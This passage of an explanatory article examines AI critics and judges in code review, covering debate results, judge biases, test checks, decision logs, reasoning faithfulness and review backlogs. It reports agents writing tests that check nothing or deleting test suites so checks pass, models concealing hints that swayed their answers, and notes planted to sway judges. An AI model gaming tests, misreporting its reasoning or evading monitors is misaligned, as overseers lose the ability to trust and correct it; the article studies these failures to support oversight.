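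From the published counts for the Opus pair, we can calculate how much the critic's agreement raises the chance that an answer is right. About 60.5 percent of the proposer's answers were right. The critic agreed with 97 percent of the right answers and 51 percent of the wrong ones, so its agreement raised the chance that an answer was right from 60.5 to 74 percent. Proposer and critic agreed on 79 of every 100 answers, and 20 of those 79 were wrong. The Gemini critic agreed with only 22 percent of wrong answers, and its agreement raised the chance from 62.5 to 88 percent.

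A critic's agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the critic gives in easily or shares the proposer's blind spots. If the Opus critic had ended up agreeing with 90 percent of the wrong answers, its agreement would have raised the chance of a right answer only from 60.5 to about 62 percent.

When Qiu and Gill used Adversarial Review only to review code, they saw critics give in. They compared the agents' comments on 100 real pull requests from SWE-PRBench with human reviewers' comments, using GPT-5.2 to decide which matched. Adversarial Review had the best score for writing code, but it came last of the four methods for reviewing it, with an F1 of 0.457. A single reviewer scored 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two independent reviewers 0.503. Adding a critic to the single reviewer therefore made its reviews slightly worse.

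Qiu and Gill describe two opposite failures. In one review, the reviewer reported a real bug and a few hedged concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. GPT-5.2 marked three of the final review's five comments as fabricated, and the F1 for that pull request was 0.250. In the other, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a real concern, which Qiu and Gill checked by hand. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic withdrew its objection, and the final review omitted the bug. MARS, whose reviewers can't persuade each other to drop a concern, reported the same bug.

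Qiu and Gill call agreement without enough evidence behind it false consensus. In the first version, the critic could only agree or disagree. The revised prompt gave it three possible verdicts:

- **Agree.** The reviewer keeps all its findings.
- **Disagree, with evidence.** The critic cites code that contradicts a finding, and the reviewer revises the finding to fit that code.
- **Disagree, with a concern.** The critic objects but can't cite contradicting code. The reviewer must then cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding.

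Under these rules, a confident reply is no longer enough, because the reviewer has to point to a line of code. Hedged findings also become harder to keep. Changing only the prompts for the same two agents raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested.

The rules make sense, but the score is weaker evidence for them than it appears. Qiu and Gill wrote the new prompt after studying failures on these 100 pull requests, then scored it on the same 100. They didn't similarly revise the other methods' prompts. The revised version also leads two independent reviewers by only 0.03. Testing it on new pull requests would show how much of the gain remains. The score also measures resemblance to human comments, so, as Qiu and Gill point out, an agent is penalized for reporting a real bug that the human reviewers missed.

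The three verdicts also don't cover objections that nobody can settle from the changed lines. In the payment example, the answer was in the gateway's documentation. A reviewer who must confirm or refute the concern from the code alone might drop it. It would be safer to keep such an objection open and block the merge until somebody has run a test or read the documentation.

### What sways a judge besides the code

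A judge's verdict can also change even when the code is the same. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks and asked which answer in each pair was correct. Models that reason at length before answering did best. But swapping the order of the two answers could substantially change a judge's accuracy, which also depended on which model had written the code.

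*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of AI suggestions that developers had chosen between while they worked. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. By the published percentages, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choice for about 18 percent of the code completions when the order changed, and GPT-5 did so for about 24 percent of the code edits. A judge whose choice changes with the order is choosing by position, at least for that pair. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

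A program can easily control for the position of the answers by asking the judge twice with the order swapped, but what people or agents write around the code is harder to control. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used the pairs from *CodeJudgeBench* and added a short note about each answer to the judge's prompt, without changing the code. The table shows how often a small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the correct one of two repairs. The note in the left column always described the first answer, and the second answer got a contrasting note.

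| Note on the first answer | First answer is correct | First answer is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| A refined revision | 84.0% | 67.5% |
| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| Preferred by 90% of developers | 69.8% | 84.3% |

If the notes had no effect, each column would have the same value in every row. Describing an answer as refined made the judge more likely to choose it, which raised accuracy when the answer was correct and lowered it when the answer was faulty. On the hardest repairs, attaching this note to the faulty answer cut accuracy from 54.5 to 36.7 percent. The claim about developers' preferences made the judge less likely to choose the answer it described.

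The word "refined" is a particular problem for review loops, because the second version of a change is by definition a refined version of the first. A judge choosing between a draft and a reviewer's rewrite may prefer the rewrite because it is newer. Such a judge might have passed some of the GPT-5.5 rewrites that broke Claude's correct programs. A team can avoid this problem by not telling the judge which version came first.

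The effect of length on judges varies. Mittal and colleagues found that judges of chat answers about code preferred longer explanations, while the developers preferred shorter ones. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that adding meaningless code to a faulty program could lead a judge to call it correct. However, the small model that Zhao and colleagues tested judged an answer less favorably when a note described it as long and detailed. They changed only the note, so a judge may react differently to an answer that is actually longer.

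The same caution applies to a judge's preference for its own model's work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists favouring answers that resemble the judge's own among the known risks. When Zhao and colleagues labelled the correct answer as coming from Qwen3-4B's own model family, the model's accuracy in judging code writing and repair changed by less than a point. The experiment tested how the judge responds to a label, but not whether it favours code written in its own style or what errors it shares with the proposer.

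Larger models can be swayed too, though small ones may be easier to sway. Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model through OpenAI's service. Its accuracy at choosing the correct one of two software tests fell from 77.5 to 62.5 percent when a note praised an answer's rich formatting and engaging trivia. Anyone who can write text that a judge will read can try to exploit such weaknesses.

*DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written code, takes several precautions. Its judge comes from a different company than the models it scores, doesn't know which model wrote an answer, and scores one answer at a time so that the order of answers can't affect the scores. Each precaution may have a drawback. Jiang and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they compared two answers than when they scored each alone, and when they saw an answer's comments and explanations as well as its code.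 Removing everything that might sway a judge would therefore remove useful information too.

Most pull requests contain only one version of a change, so the judge scores it alone. When there are two versions, an orchestrator can ask the judge to compare them in both orders and count a changed answer as no decision. The orchestrator also needs a rule for missing verdicts. One general-purpose Qwen setup that Zhao and colleagues tried gave a usable verdict for only about 44 percent of its inputs, often because it kept writing until it reached its length limit. An orchestrator that treats a missing verdict as approval would merge every change that didn't get a usable one.

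### What running a test adds

The judges in the debate experiment read programs without running them, and running them would have easily prevented some of their mistakes. In one debate, running the program with an input of zero would have shown that it printed 4. In another, the critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot a step that lowers a counter, and reported that the program returned −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace, a disagreement that running the program would have settled.

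Elasky and colleagues found that critics raised false objections of this kind against a correct answer in 3.0 to 10.7 percent of the programming debates, but in less than 2 percent of the puzzle debates. They think the rates differ because a made-up rule is hard to reconcile with several worked examples, while a made-up trace of a program looks plausible to anyone who doesn't run it. A software team can run the program, so the judge can require each critic to supply an input and the result it expects, run the disputed version on that input, and throw out the objection if the result is correct.

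A passing test is weaker evidence than a failing one. The ratio for agreement also applies to tests, so a pass is good evidence only if a faulty change would probably have failed. The first three payment tests didn't meet that condition. In BigCodeBench, the check by Elasky and colleagues raised 243 flags for tests so weak that a trivial or dummy program could pass them.

Other tests reject correct programs. One BigCodeBench task asks for a program that cleans up file names. A test gives it three files whose names all reduce to "txt" and then requires three files with exactly that name in the folder, which no file system allows. Every correct program adds something to keep the names distinct, so it fails. Flaws like this can also make a judge's correct decisions look wrong. In an earlier experiment on the original BigCodeBench, debate appeared to raise the judge's false-accept rate from 30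 to 90 percent. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faulty descriptions and tests, so some of the accepts counted as false must have been correct.

An agent can also make the tests meaningless itself. In *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research*, Miranda (2026) warns that models may write tests that check nothing, such as one asserting only that true is true, or quietly delete the test suite so that the automatic checks pass. He has Claude Code, Codex and Gemini review each of his pull requests independently, but still leaves the decision to people.

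The simplest protection is to keep the old tests where the proposer can't edit them and have the orchestrator run them. The orchestrator can also run each new test on the code from before the repair, as in the payment example. A test that asserts that true is true passes on both versions, which shows that it doesn't check the repair. Neither step shows whether the tests cover what the user wanted, and a model's judgment about that is again an opinion.

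### Measuring a judge before relying on it

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic and the judge on a small set of cases with known answers before using debate. A software team could build such a set from old changes, including some that later turned out to be faulty. The team would then record how often the judge accepts the faulty changes without the critic, how often the critic objects to them, and whether the judge does better after reading the critic's objection.

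The set can't be very small. If a judge accepts 12 of 30 faulty changes, its measured false-accept rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 18 points either way. Thirty changes are enough to detect a judge that accepts nearly everything, but not to choose between two decent ones. Using old changes also limits the test to faults that somebody eventually noticed, which may be easier to find than the rest.

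When tests can't measure a quality, the judge's scores have to be compared with people's. The judge in *DevBench* scores how relevant and helpful a piece of code is. Three people scored 450 of the same pieces, and the judge's scores correlated with their average at 0.81, but the judge and the people disagreed widely on 50 of the pieces, or 11 percent. A judge can therefore correlate well with people overall and still differ from them on many individual decisions, such as whether to merge a change.

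Once the judge is in use, a person can look for false accepts by rechecking a random sample of the changes it accepted. If the person rechecks 50 changes and finds no faults, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than 6 percent of accepted changes are faulty, provided the person would have spotted the faults. If 6 percent were faulty, a sample of 50 would contain no faulty changes only about 5 percent of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). Lowering the limit to 1 percent would require rechecking about 300 changes and finding no faults.

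## What a log of the judge's reasons can and cannot show

Rechecking old decisions is much easier if the orchestrator has kept a record of each one. For the payment change, where a retry after a timeout could charge a customer twice, the entry in the decision log might look like this (the identifiers are as fictional as the shop):

```
change:        payments/charge.py, retry after a timeout
versions:      a41f (returned), c09e (accepted)
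proposer:      model A, build 2026-09-02, prompt proposer-v7
critic:        model B, build 2026-08-20, prompt critic-v4
judge:         model A, build 2026-09-02, prompt judge-v11
objection:     Line 6 of a41f treats every timeout as a failed charge.
               If the gateway charged the card before the timeout,
               the next attempt charges it again.
reply:         Proposer: the gateway ignores duplicate requests.
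evidence:      Gateway documentation, saved copy d77: the gateway
               recognises duplicates only by a shared key.
               Lines 4-5 of a41f send no key.
test:          test_late_timeout_charges_once
               a41f: FAILED (2 charges, expected 1)
               c09e: passed, and so did the rest of the suite
               run again with: ./run-check late_timeout c09e
decision:      c09e accepted, 2026-10-12, 14:20
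reason:        All three attempts now carry the same key, so the
               gateway should charge the card once.
dissent:       None on c09e. On a41f, the proposer disputed the
               objection until the test failed.
doubts:        1. The fake gateway only imitates the documented rule.
               2. After three timeouts the customer may press "Pay"
                  again. Passed to a person as ticket 518.
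may overrule:  owner of the payments code
```

The orchestrator can fill in most of this from the version history and the test system. The models only have to write the objection, the reply, the reason and the doubts.

The version numbers show that the judge accepted version c09e and no later version. If a prompt turns out to have a flaw, the build and prompt numbers help identify the other changes judged with it, which the flaw may also have affected. In this entry, those numbers also show that the proposer and the judge ran on the same model, so a reader should give their agreement less weight. The person allowed to overrule the judge does not have to be the person responsible for the change after the merge.

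### Transcripts, reasons and evidence

A log can hold the raw transcript, reasons written for a reader, and pointers to evidence. The transcript contains everything the agents read and wrote, including a model's chain of thought, which is the text it generates before its answer. The written reasons are a short account, like the "reason" field above. A pointer refers to evidence that exists apart from the model's account, such as a line in a stored version, a saved page of documentation, or a test with the command that reruns it.

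*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between an agent's own testimony, notes that a program has organised but nobody has checked, and evidence backed by a check that the reviewing system ran itself.

Transcripts are the most complete record and the hardest to use. Guo and colleagues had six models review other agents' code, and none did best with the full transcript. One model caught only 17 percent of the omissions when it had the full transcript. A team may not get the whole transcript, either. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain that companies have reasons to withhold a model's raw reasoning, since competitors could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Raw reasoning can also be so hard to follow that OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations"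 beside the original text in a recent report on misbehaving agents.

Programmers already keep simpler records. A commit message is an author's short note explaining the change in a saved version. An architecture decision record is about a page on one important design choice, covering the situation, alternatives, decision and consequences. The shop might write one to require an idempotency key on every payment request, but not for each retry.

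People often don't record the reasons for a code change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 34 percent of pull request descriptions were empty, and another in which up to 52 percent of bug-fixing commits had no link to the reported bug. An orchestrator writes a log entry every time. It also records the objection and the failed test, which an author has little reason to mention in a commit message.

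A person writing a commit message can explain why the shop wanted retries at all. If the reason was that one large customer had complained about error messages, the log entry would include it only if somebody had told the agents. Kamalı and colleagues propose summarizing every review and keeping the summary as a memory for later work. This would make old reviews easier to find, but it couldn't recover information the agents never had.

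### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

According to the entry, the judge accepted c09e because all three attempts carry the same key. That is a good reason to accept the change, but something else may have produced the decision. A language model generates both its verdict and its reasons token by token, and it can generate a plausible reason for almost any verdict. A judge that favours refined versions, like some that Zhao and colleagues tested, could have accepted c09e because it was newer and then written the same sentence about the key.

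Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Davies and Bearman list three ways a model's reasoning can fail to do so, and each needs its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then makes up a justification. Researchers plant a hint that sways the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs to write the text to work out its answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers alter or remove parts of the reasoning and check whether the answers get worse as expected.
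- The model hides information in its choice or order of words. Researchers reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and check whether performance drops.

The usual way to test a judge is to plant a hint in its prompt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls a judge "cue-invariant" if an irrelevant change to its prompt alters neither its decision nor its explanation.

The six judges tested in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) did badly by that standard. Each judge chose the better of two answers and gave a short reason. The researchers labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku picked the first answer 71 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, and none of its reasons mentioned the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o shifted by 30 points and never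 mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57 percent of its reasons on the factual questions but still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning the dates didn't remove their influence. All six models are now old, and none was judging code.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared what models write while thinking with what they then tell the user. He gave 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. They followed the hint to a wrong answer 10,506 times. The visible answer omitted the hint in 67 percent of these cases, but the thinking text omitted it in only 12 percent. Results varied widely between models, and GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 visible answers.

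Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, including common ones such as "source" and "pattern". A thinking text of thousands of tokens may contain these by chance, so the real gap could be smaller. Still, the gap is a good reason to store the transcript when the team can get it, even if nobody reads it until something goes wrong.

A model can also mention a hint without recording that it decided to follow it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, measured this stricter requirement in 15 open-weight models. They gave each model information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the answer followed them. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and R is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision to do so, then:

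share that follow it silently = F × (1 − R)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40 percent of those record the decision, 30 percent of all answers follow it silently.

In all 15 models, R was lower when the information came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also followed the preference silently in a larger share of answers when the information came from a tool. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. A judge of code gets much of its material through tools, which it uses to open files, read documentation and collect test results. Gema and colleagues tested opinions rather than code, but if the effect carries over, the judge's reasoning will be least complete about this material, which it depends on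 most.

For the leading commercial models, the evidence comes mostly from the companies that sell them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI saw no sign of information hidden in the wording. The tests show that a newer model doesn't necessarily leave a more reliable record, but they don't show that the reasons given by a judge reviewing payment code are false, since that judge hasn't been told to evade monitoring.

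Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, although the more powerful ones score better. Google describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still legible. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much for a fair comparison.

Written reasons can still help predict how a model will behave. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted another model's behavior with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 4 to 11 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Reading many of a judge's reasons may therefore help a team learn how the judge tends to decide, even though no single reason reliably explains the decision it accompanies.

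### Evidence a reader can check

A team can decide whether a change is sound without knowing what influenced the judge. Anyone can open a41f and see that lines 4 and 5 send no key, or rerun the late-timeout test. Both checks would be just as good as evidence even if the judge had picked its verdict at random.

Guo and colleagues collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix bugs from real reports, and 101 were faulty, mostly because something was missing. One fix was supposed to make the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of database search. The agent added a test and a check for those two values. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the check still let 1 through, as trying that value shows. A log entry recording that the agent had added the check and a test would be accurate, but a reader could easily take it as proof that the fix worked.

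Guo and colleagues then gave their six reviewing models different records of the same changes. With organised but unchecked notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 69 percent of the faulty changes and 62 percent of the sound ones. With the results of the official hidden tests, it made no mistakes on 122 changes, and five of the six models improved on both measures. Those results almost tell the reviewer the answer, and Guo and colleagues present this only as an upper limit because a working team has no official tests.

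They also tried tests written by a model, keeping a test only if it failed on the code before the fix. The fix was faulty in 82 percent of cases where such a test still failed afterwards, and sound in only 30 percent of cases where it passed. About 74 percent of all the fixes in that set were faulty, so neither result is as informative as it seems. The late-timeout test also failed on the code before the fix. Its pass on c09e is good evidence that the double charge it imitates is gone, but very little evidence about other faults.

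A judge's report of a test result is less reliable than the result itself. Guo and colleagues audited cases in which a small model rejected a correct change even though the official results supported it. In each case, the model wrote that the tests had failed, but the evidence it cited showed that they had passed. The orchestrator should therefore copy results directly from the test system into the log.

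A correct verdict can come with false reasons. In *Solver to System* (2026), an expert examined 20 cases in which an agent had correctly judged a scientific program faulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten of the explanations, and the expert found false claims about the code in four of those ten.

People can also check some rejections by running code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* proposes running the judge's suggested fix and the original code on the same additional tests. If the original already behaves correctly, the judge was probably wrong to reject it.

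### Whether written critiques help people decide

When the judge is a person, the critic's objections are meant to help them decide. OpenAI studied this in *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders and others, 2022) and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and others, 2024). People found more flaws with a model's critiques, but the critics also invented flaws. Guo and colleagues summarise the two studies as showing that critics catch more bugs but often nitpick. The critics in both studies were far weaker than current models.

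The nitpicking matters because a reviewer's attention is limited. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones. Kamalı and colleagues suggest that automated support can draw attention towards the easier problems.

An explanation that defends a wrong answer can also mislead the judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers involving both images and text. The judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation came with them. When an explanation was added, judges accepted 36 to 39 percent of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. With an empty explanation that gave no support for the answer, the figure was only 10 percent. Explanations written to persuade worked no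 better than ordinary ones, so a proposer can mislead a judge just as well without any intent to deceive.

Unchecked warnings can keep models from accepting correct changes. Guo and colleagues showed three models 61 correct changes with organised notes about what might be missing. The models accepted only 12, 5 and 7, though the larger models often declined to decide rather than reject the change. With official test results, they accepted 49, 61 and 61.

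The readers in both experiments were models, and people may be easier or harder to sway. The cognitive surrender that Shaw and Nave describe suggests that people can be swayed in a similar way. A sensible precaution is to have people examine the code and evidence and form their own view before they see the verdict and the reasons for it. The expert in *Solver to System* worked this way, filling in the same form as the model that graded the explanations, but without seeing the model's answers.

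Asking for reasons can also change the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that prompts requiring an explanation and a fix could sharply increase false rejects while reducing false accepts. If a team measures its judge's error rates without a log and then asks for reasons, those rates may no longer apply, so the team should measure them with the logging prompt in place.

### Tracing faults and sampling old decisions

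Suppose customers report double charges five months after the merge. Investigators use the log to trace the problem to c09e. The first doubt recorded for c09e is that nobody had tested the real gateway, so they know to look there first. If they find the judge's prompt was at fault, they can search for every other change accepted under judge-v11. Neither step depends on whether the judge's stated reason was the real one.

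Monperrus expects agents' reviews to become structured records that a team can search and analyse, and he wants each reviewing agent to sign its work with a cryptographic identity. The log has to preserve the judge's original opinion, because running the judge again gives a new one, possibly from a different model. Monperrus calls agent reviews "deterministic" and says a team can rerun them at any point, which is true of a well-built test but not of a judge. Guo and colleagues asked each reviewing model five times and took the majority, which would be pointless if it always gave the same answer. The company behind a model may also withdraw it, as Google is doing with Jules.

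A log also provides the list of decisions from which to draw a random sample. Suppose a judge has accepted 2,000 changes, and people recheck 200 of them and find six faulty. The best estimate is that 3 percent of the accepted changes are faulty. For a share this close to zero, the usual two standard errors either way give a poor interval, and the Wilson formula does better:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

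Here p is 0.03, n is 200, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result runs from 1.4 to 6.4 percent, or from about 28 to 128 faulty changes among the 2,000. (The same formula reproduces the interval in *Solver to System*, where the expert and the grading model agreed in 19 of 20 cases on whether the explanation named a real defect. The interval there is 76 to 99 percent.)

This 3 percent is the share of accepted changes that are faulty. To find what share of faulty changes the judge accepts, the team must also recheck refused changes. Suppose the judge refused 500 changes, and the team estimates from a sample that 350 of them were faulty. Adding the roughly 60 faulty changes that the judge accepted gives about 410 faulty changes, so the judge accepted about 15 percent of them. Uncertainty about the accepted changes alone widens that estimate to a range of 7 to 27 percent.

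The people rechecking the changes also miss faults. If they spot only 60 percent, the six they found mean the sample contains about ten, and the estimated share of faulty changes rises from 3 to 5 percent. Reading the judge's reasons first could make them miss more. Small improvements are also hard to confirm. To show reliably that a new prompt has cut the share of faulty changes from 3 to 1.5 percent, a team would have to recheck about 1,500 accepted changes from before the switch and 1,500 from after.

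A simple random sample is also a poor way to learn about rare but dangerous changes. If 100 of the 2,000 accepted changes affect payments, a sample of 200 will include only about ten of them. The team could instead recheck all 100 and another 100 chosen at random from the rest, then weight the two results by group size.

Storing the log takes almost no human time, but reading all 2,000 entries at two minutes each takes about 67 hours. Thoroughly rechecking 200 changes at 20 minutes each takes the same time. Reading every entry mainly shows whether the judge's reasons sound plausible, and may lead the reader to trust the judge more than it deserves. Rechecking gives the team an error rate and may catch faults before customers do. Most teams would do better to store everything, read an entry when something breaks or the judge has recorded a serious doubt, and spend the remaining hours rechecking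 a sample of changes.

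## How much code now waits for human review

The time a team spends rechecking old decisions leaves less time for reviewing new changes. Monperrus and Ronacher both assume that agents already produce more changes than people can read. Three large studies from 2026 help to test that assumption, but they track the spread of AI coding tools in general, so they can't isolate the effect of adding a critic and a judge.

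### More than 700 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied records from Jellyfish, a company that measures the work of engineering teams. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the data cover more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. After a company introduced coding agents, its lines of code rose by 30 percent on average and its pull requests by 23 percent. But teams didn't close significantly more tickets, which track tasks and features.

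TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes the method as difference-in-differences. Chen and Stratton compared the change at each company after it adopted agents with the change at companies that adopted at other times. If pull requests rose by 30 percent at a company that had just adopted agents and by 7 percent elsewhere, the estimate would be about 23 percent. The method removes trends that all the companies share, but not the effects of anything else a company changed when it adopted agents, such as its deadlines. By the end, 95 percent of the companies had agents, so few without them remained for comparison. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest rise in finished work.

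The average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49 percent, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to the text of TechRadar's *Les agents IA écrivent beaucoup plus de code, mais les humains ralentissent*. Comments per pull request rose by 35 percent. The article's summary gives 49 percent as the rise in comments, but this must be a mistake, because the two averages match a 49 percent rise in time.

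These figures allow a rough estimate of how much code is waiting. In a steady state, the number of open pull requests equals the number opened per day times the average number of days each stays open. A company that opened 10 a day would have had about 70 open at once. With 23 percent more pull requests, each open for 49 percent longer, it would have about 129. The estimate is crude because it multiplies averages from hundreds of companies and leaves out pull requests that nobody merges, but it suggests that the number of open pull requests grew by more than 80 percent.

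The other figures suggest that people are doing more review work. The longer wait alone doesn't show this, since a pull request can stay open for ten days and take its reviewer twenty minutes. Reviewers asked for corrections on nearly twice the share of pull requests, and the share of employees who review rose by 14 percent. Four in five of the companies used some AI review by March 2026, but agents wrote only 23 percent of the review comments. With 23 percent more pull requests and 35 percent more comments on each, people must still have written at least a quarter more comments than before.

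Jellyfish's own publications appear to conflict with the finding of longer delays. Jellyfish summarised a preliminary version of the study, with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, and added that its own data showed pull requests moving faster. Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* also reports falling cycle times, for November 2025 to January 2026. This may be partly because, if cycle time is measured from when a developer begins writing, faster writing can shorten the whole cycle even while review gets slower. A general trend across companies can also differ from the effect of adopting agents. Until someone reconciles the figures, the rise in volume is better established than the rise in delay.

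### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

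To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Of the 564 developers in the main sample, 113 never adopted the tools. In the researchers' preferred model, output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and reached 46 percent above the earlier level as use accumulated. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with coworkers who hadn't yet adopted, gave smaller average effects that weren't statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Developers also chose when to start, and productive ones accumulate more AI-written code because they write more code overall. The true effect could therefore be well below a doubling.

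Whatever the cause, each reviewer had more to review. The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. He and colleagues conclude that the load per reviewer doubled. Their figure seems to include pull requests that no person reviewed. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, so the number of human-reviewed pull requests per reviewer grew to about 1.6 times its earlier level. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

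Pull requests grew in size, which suggests that developers didn't split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The additional code was mostly in newer parts of the system. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

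After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests that month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues think the delay occurs because developers write code faster but reviewing capacity hasn't grown to match, though the labelled changes may also have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

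Quality held up on the measures available. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. But at the usage level of April 2026, the number of reverts per developer had grown to 1.4 times its earlier level, while the number of all pull requests had grown to 1.8 times. Many defects never lead to a revert. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

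They expect other companies to gain less, because this one paid for AI tools without limits and had many new repositories. Automated review also spread from about 19 to 84 percent of its pull requests while developers were getting used to new tools and working towards the target. These data don't show how long the queue would have been without the automated reviewers.

### From code to releases

On GitHub, too, developers using AI tools produce much more code but only a little more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of AI use. It estimates the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks alone. Developers using all three produced about 17 times as many lines of code, 2.5 times as many pull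 requests, and 1.3 times as many releases as they otherwise would have.

The same paper also gives separate figures for agents that work alongside the developer, which raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) gives a sample of more than 500,000 developers for what appears to be the same research, while the working paper from May and MIT Sloan's summary from September both give more than 100,000.

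Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been about equally active in the same calendar week one year earlier. They avoided comparing adopters with people who seemed not to be using AI at the same date, because many of those people were probably using it privately. Anything else that changed during that year could also affect the result, but the researchers found no difference in trends between the two groups before adoption, which makes a large bias less likely.

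They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort later on. If code (X) and human effort (H) have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of one stage is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

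When code (X) and human effort (H) both equal 1, output (Y) is also 1. From there, doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by only 21 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26 percent.

The data don't show which human step delays the work. Slow review, slow testing or slow decisions about what to release would each produce this pattern. A project may also put more into each release without releasing more often. Most of the evidence comes from public repositories, where some developers have no colleague to review their code. The evidence includes little private company software.

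### What people in the industry report

LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that*). Of these, 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25 percent since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67 percent said pull requests had grown larger.

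Reviews had become slower for 38 percent of respondents and faster for 25 percent. 47 percent said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. People may still look at that code too, and the figure includes both organisations where one agent rereads its own work and those that use a separate critic and judge.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies think human review is too slow. If LeadDev had chosen the 377 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. People who agree to answer questions about AI code review may have stronger views on it than most. The survey is better evidence that many teams feel the pressure than it is of the exact share.

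Kerner also cites a survey by the outsourcing company BairesDev, in which 67 percent of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. Much of that increase could be because there was more AI-generated code to review. The survey doesn't show that their total review time rose as much.

### Why a little more code can mean a much longer wait

Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day and receives 8. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is:

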